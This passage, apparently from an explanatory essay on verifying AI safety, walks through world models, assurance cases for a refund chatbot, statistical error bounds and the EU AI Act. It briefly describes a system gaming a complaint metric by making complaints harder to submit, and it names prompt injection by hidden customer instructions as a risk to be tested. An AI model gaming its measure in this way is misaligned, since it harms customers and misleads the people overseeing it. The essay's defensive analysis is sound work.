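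For a chatbot, the specification may be even harder to write than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, including who follows it and how. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

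Developers could measure something easier than harm, such as the number of complaints. This measure may work well until a system starts to optimise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A capable system might reduce complaints by making them harder to submit. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, and ideally want people to settle those criteria through collective deliberation. Deliberation would make the specification more legitimate, but a majority could still be wrong about ethics.

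### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics have focused on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. He argues that even with complete rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove much about the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that one group of proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

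Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that must be observed. They propose including uncertainty in the model, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. Where people's behaviour is too complex to predict, the model can include a range of possible actions, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. Monitors can also check for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system.

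They also argue that an AI capable of endangering humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee needs a model that covers everything relevant that could go wrong, while a dangerous AI only needs one good enough to find a single plan that works. People might also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

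Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Regulators can then challenge them, as they do in other safety-critical industries. This advantage, which explicit ethical rules share, doesn't require the world model to be perfect. It is a reason to state assumptions openly, but a guarantee also requires them to be true.

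Of the three components, the verifier has advanced most since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to automate much of the specialised work of formal proof, and by 2026 Claude was proving that test programs for 123 software libraries would not crash. World models are less developed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn both a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. It cites early results in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduced, but it presents the combination as a vision for future research. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates and lead to unsafe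 decisions.

Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is already illegal to sell a drug without them. To show that proofs about learned systems are possible, he describes software that extracts the method a neural network has learned for adding numbers and rewrites it in Python. His team then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and addition has an exact specification that nobody disputes.

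Useful guarantees may come sooner for tasks that need no general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that provably block logins without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Biologists would still have to choose which pathogens to rule out, and the proof would not protect against a dangerous one they left out.

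## What evidence would justify relying on such a system in use?

Stating assumptions is useful only if someone tests them. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, engineers do both in an *assurance case*, which consists of a precise claim about a system, an argument for the claim, and evidence for every assumption in the argument. The evidence can include proofs, test results, inspections and records from use. Anyone who doubts the claim can check the evidence for the assumption they distrust.

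### An assurance case for a refund chatbot

Suppose an airline adds a checker like Amazon's to its chatbot and passes every unapproved answer to an employee. It might claim:

*Of the approved answers about refunds, fewer than one in 10,000 conflicts with the refund policy in force that day.*

The claim counts errors per approved answer, so the airline can't satisfy it just by approving very few answers, as it could with measured soundness. Answers based on last year's policy count as errors. The claim doesn't cover what the airline legally owes, which was the question in Moffatt's case.

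An approved answer agrees with the policy if the rules, the translation, the solver's verdict, the displayed conclusion and the customer's facts are all correct. If each of these five is wrong for at most one approved answer in 50,000, then at most one approved answer in 10,000 is wrong, because at worst the five error rates add up. The airline also needs evidence that attacks and updates don't raise these rates, and that customers still get help when the checker doesn't approve their answers.

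| Assumption | Example of a failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The rules match the policy | A rule omits the exception for passengers denied boarding | Refund staff judge scenarios that the solver generates from the rules |
| The translation is faithful | The model treats "I fly home tomorrow" as completed travel | Reviewers compare formulas with a random sample of real conversations |
| The solver's verdict is correct | A bug produces a wrong verdict | An independent program rechecks every verdict |
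| The customer sees that verdict | A friendly summary reverses it | A program compares the displayed conclusion with the verdict |
| The customer's facts are true | The customer gives the wrong travel date | Software compares the facts with the booking record |
| Hostile text can't cause a false approval | A customer pastes in hidden instructions | Specialists attack the system |
| The version in use is the one tested | The supplier updates the language model | Software records every version, and staff repeat the tests after a change |
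| Customers still get help after an abstention | The software shows the unapproved answer anyway | Auditors follow a sample of these cases to the end |

When a solver generates a scenario from the rules, its verdict is certain to follow from them. An expert who disagrees with that verdict has therefore found an error in the rules, as Bayless and colleagues, who developed Amazon's checker, explain. When a question in ordinary language gets the wrong verdict, the error could be in either the rules or the translation. AWS therefore recommends testing the rules with generated scenarios and the translation with written questions.

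Since November 2025 the product can also write the test questions from the policy document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). This saves work, but questions based on a document are unlikely to cover a case that it omits. For example, when Bayless and colleagues vetted Ryanair's policy, they found it unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it, which only the airline can settle.

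Software can also help people review rules. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) presents PolicySummarizer, which describes in readable language the requests that a computer access policy allows. In a study of 41 practitioners, it improved fault detection by more than 50 percentage points on the hardest task. Refund policies may be harder to summarise, but an airline could run the same kind of study with its own staff.

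Amazon's checker returns the relevant rules with each Valid, Invalid or Impossible verdict, which gives a separate theorem prover enough information to recheck it. The explanation shown to the customer needs its own test. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) distinguishes verifying a decision from verifying the explanation for it. A system might correctly tell a customer that she is not eligible but give the wrong reason, leading her to appeal on the wrong grounds.

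A solver can't detect a false premise that is consistent with the rules. An airline's booking record shows when a customer flew, but not whether her grandmother died. For facts like that, the airline can ask for a document or state the condition in the answer, as in "You are eligible if your grandmother died before you travelled."

A system's performance on ordinary customers' questions is poor evidence of how it will handle attackers, who choose their text because it causes failures. Attack tests don't give an error rate either, but they can support a more modest claim, such as that four specialists spent two weeks trying to obtain a false approval and failed.

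With the vetted Ryanair policy, Amazon's system approved 20 of 62 test answers. At that rate, about two-thirds of the chatbot's answers would need revision or an employee's help. If overworked employees gave those customers wrong answers, the airline's service could get worse even though its claim about approved answers was true.

### How many approved answers must people check?

The most direct test covers all the links together. Auditors draw a random sample of approved answers, and people who know the policy work out the right answers without seeing the chatbot's. If a share *p* of approved answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is

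(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Approved answers checked, with no errors | Upper bound on the share that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
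| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

If the true error rate were above the bound, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The airline therefore needs about 30,000 checked approvals with no errors to support its claim. At five minutes each, the checks would take 2,500 hours. If the auditors expect to find one error, they need about 47,000 checks for the same bound. They should fix the number in advance, because extending the sample until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

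Amazon's 20 approvals on the vetted Ryanair policy included no errors, but the true error rate among approved answers could still be as high as about 14 per cent. The developers also held back only about a third of the tests while they revised the rules. If seven of the 20 approvals came from the held-back tests, the upper bound based on those seven alone is 35 per cent. Measured soundness was reported as 100 per cent, but with no wrong approvals in 62 decisions, the true figure could be as low as about 95 per cent. Showing 99 per cent would take about 300 decisions with no wrong approvals.

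These bounds assume that the tests were a random sample of the questions customers ask, but they were not. Some were sentences copied from the policy, some were questions and answers from a language model, and the rest came from three people.

### Why repeated runs count for less

If a tester asks a chatbot the same refund question 30,000 times and every approved answer is right, the 3/*n* rule puts an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the error rate of approved answers to that question. The tester has still learned almost nothing about any other question.

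Amazon's main test had a milder version of this problem, because it ran each item three times. It produced 179 approvals, ten of them wrong. If all the approvals were independent, the upper bound on the share of wrong approvals would be about 9 per cent. If each item always got the same verdict, the approvals would represent only about 60 items, perhaps four of them wrong, and the bound would be about 15 per cent. The right bound is probably in between, because the models' translations vary from run to run but tend to fail on the same items.

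Real conversations can also be very similar to each other. After a storm, thousands of customers may ask about the same cancelled flights, so a sample from that day is weak evidence about the rest of the year. Auditors can avoid this by sampling at random from the whole period covered by the claim.

The error rate in one area can also be high even when the overall bound is low. If only 30 of the 30,000 checked approvals concern bereavement fares, the bound for those alone is about 10 per cent, even if all 30 are correct. To show that fewer than one in 100 approved answers about bereavement fares is wrong, the auditors need to check about 300 of them and find no errors, so they should sample extra cases from that group.

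### Failures too rare to find by testing

Testing can check a refund chatbot's target, but the targets for some safety-critical software are too strict to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system whose probability of failure must be at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

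Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure falls to 16 days. But they point out that testers also must check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This is the main obstacle for chatbots, which can generate 30,000 answers much faster than people can check them.

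A language model could do the checking, but its mistakes would weaken the bound. If it overlooked half of the wrong approvals, 30,000 answers without a reported error would support a bound of one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000. The auditors would need people to measure how often the model overlooks errors.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what a run without failures implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no information about the system, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing, after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, is

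*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is one half. If we count answers instead of hours, a system that has approved 30,000 answers without an error has a roughly even chance of making at least one error in the next 30,000 it approves.

The observer needs other evidence to be confident of much more than this, and Littlewood and Strigini find that the usual kinds add less than people expect. One kind is a developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. This also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone measured their success.

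Another kind of evidence is agreement between separately built versions. But versions can fail together even if their developers work independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of all questions are hard, and each of two translators independently gets half of the hard ones wrong and none of the easy ones. Each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and both are wrong 2.5 per cent of the time, which is ten times the 0.25 per cent expected if their errors were independent across all questions. This may partly explain why Amazon's three translations share so many mistakes.

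Fixing errors has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent errors first. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, removing faults raised the average time between failures less than fourfold, from about 290 to about 1,050 units, but took almost 12 times as much total testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so strong confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures.

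### When a proof adds confidence

A proof can support a claim that would take too long to test, but it applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini regard a possible mismatch between this description and the real product as a more fundamental problem than errors in the proof. In 1993 they thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none that yet qualified. A short program that turns the verdict "unsatisfiable" into the words "Not eligible" might qualify today.

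Returning to the subject in Littlewood and Strigini (2011), *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they suggest treating proof as evidence that a program may have no faults at all. This combines easily with testing. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent confident that a solver has no faults, and testing indicates that a faulty one would give a wrong verdict at most once in 1,000 questions. The chance of a wrong verdict on the next question is then at most

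0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000.

Justifying the 99 per cent is the difficult part. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The false proof that Lean's kernel accepted in July 2026 would belong in such a record.

For the refund chatbot, proof can greatly reduce doubt about the solver and the program that displays its verdict. People still have to check the translation by sampling, because no proof can establish what a customer meant. Even with a perfect solver, a hybrid system therefore needs about as many checked approvals as any other system to support the same claim.

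### What customers have reported

The published evidence from companies that use Amazon's checker is mostly about speed. In a case study by AWS, Amazon Logistics, Amazon's own delivery business, uses the checker to review designs for electric vehicle charging points. An engineer used to spend about eight hours comparing each proposal with the technical specifications, and the new system takes minutes. AWS promises "no probabilistic uncertainty", but Claude Opus 4.6 first reads each proposal and extracts the values for the solver to check. If it misread the size of a cable, the solver would check the wrong number.

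In another case study by AWS, the financial software company PitCrew reports that it has encoded 40 sets of rules and cut two weeks of cross-checking to 30 minutes. Marketing posts that used to wait three days for review now clear in 30 seconds. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, a copy of an AWS post from April 2026, adds that the carmaker Lucid Motors cut its financial forecasting time from weeks to less than a minute. The education company FETG reduced the effort of setting up rules by up to 80 per cent.

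None of these accounts gives a rate of wrong approvals. The time savings may be real and valuable, but a review can also become faster by missing more problems. Amazon Logistics could measure that rate by having engineers do the old eight-hour review on a random sample of approved proposals, without seeing the system's results. If they checked a hundred proposals and found no wrong approvals, the upper bound on the rate would be about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The check would take 800 hours.

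Independent evaluations of Amazon's checker are hard to find. The tests of legal research tools show that outsiders can evaluate commercial products if they have access, register their questions in advance and use qualified graders. A controlled trial would go further by randomly assigning customers to a chatbot with or without the checker and comparing how many received wrong information. Trials of hybrid systems have so far been small. Sigloch and Benzmüller had one expert use theirs and say it still needs testing in legal and financial settings.

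A system can also be called "verified" without formally checking its answers. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) describes an Amazon system called Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence. It translates accounting and regulatory rules into formulas, as Amazon's checker does, but then puts them in the language model's prompt as guidance. No solver tests the answer against them. The system answered 94.7 per cent of a set of financial questions correctly, compared with 52.4 per cent for ordinary document retrieval, and the rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of the improvement. About one answer in 19 was still wrong, and users get no verdict showing which ones.

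### What the law and technical standards require

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Article 15 of the version published in July 2024 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Systems must also be resilient to errors and to outsiders' attempts to manipulate them.

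These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). For AI embedded in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026). A chatbot that explains an airline's refund policy doesn't appear to belong to any of these groups, but a system that assesses loan applicants could.

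Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a proof. The duty to state the measure is useful, but how useful depends on which measure the provider chooses. Amazon could truthfully report the result of its main test as 99.4 per cent measured soundness or as 15 per cent recall. A buyer would need at least the precision and the recall to understand the result.

Older standards for safety-critical software, such as the international standard IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems, directly address the problem of rare failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at the highest safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. It also recommends development practices that become stricter as the possible harm increases. In 2011,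 Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that the standard's users still didn't agree on what following those practices implied about a system's reliability. Compliance with such a standard is evidence of careful work, but it doesn't replace a measured error rate.

### A minimum public report

Customers can't judge a guarantee if the company doesn't share its assurance case. The company could publish the essentials in a page or two without revealing any customer's data. The table gives an invented example covering three months of an airline's refund chatbot.

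| What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Specification | Approved answers agree with version 14 of the refund policy; the rules are public |
| Trusted base | The rules, the translation models, the booking records, the display program and the program that rechecks verdicts |
| Coverage | The checker approved 32,000 of 100,000 answers |
| Precision | Auditors checked 3,000 random approvals and found one error; with 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.16 per cent are wrong |
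| Recall | About 46 per cent |
| Subgroups | Auditors checked 300 approvals about bereavement fares and found no errors; at most 1 per cent are wrong |
| After an abstention | Employees replied within a median of four hours; auditors found 12 errors in 400 replies |
| Changes | The airline replaced a translation model on 3 May and restarted the audit |

To calculate recall, the auditors also need to check unapproved answers. In this example they checked 500 of the 68,000 and found that 280, or 56 per cent, were correct. That suggests the checker failed to approve about 38,000 correct answers, so it approved about 32,000 of 70,000 correct answers.

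The sample should come from real conversations, so that any errors in it are ones the chatbot actually made. The errors in Amazon's main test were mostly artificial. The auditors should be independent of the team that wrote the rules, since someone who misread the policy when writing a rule would probably misread it again when checking an answer.

Frequent changes to a system make a very low error rate hard to demonstrate. The airline in the example approves about 10,700 answers a month, so auditors would need almost three months to reach 30,000 even if they checked every one. An airline that changed its rules or models every month could never check enough answers from one version. Some changes may happen without anyone deciding on them. The AWS post from April describes a design in which software searches government websites for new regulations, an AI agent identifies the changes, and the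 system updates its own rules.

When the rules change, a solver can help preserve some of the earlier evidence. If the airline changes only its baggage rules, the solver can prove that the old and new versions give the same result in every bereavement case, so earlier checks of the bereavement rules remain valid. The translation still needs new checks, because the models choose from a list of variables, and a new baggage variable could change how they translate a question about a bereavement fare. If the airline replaces a translation model, the solver can't show that the new one translates customers' questions as the old one did, so the audit of translations has to start again.
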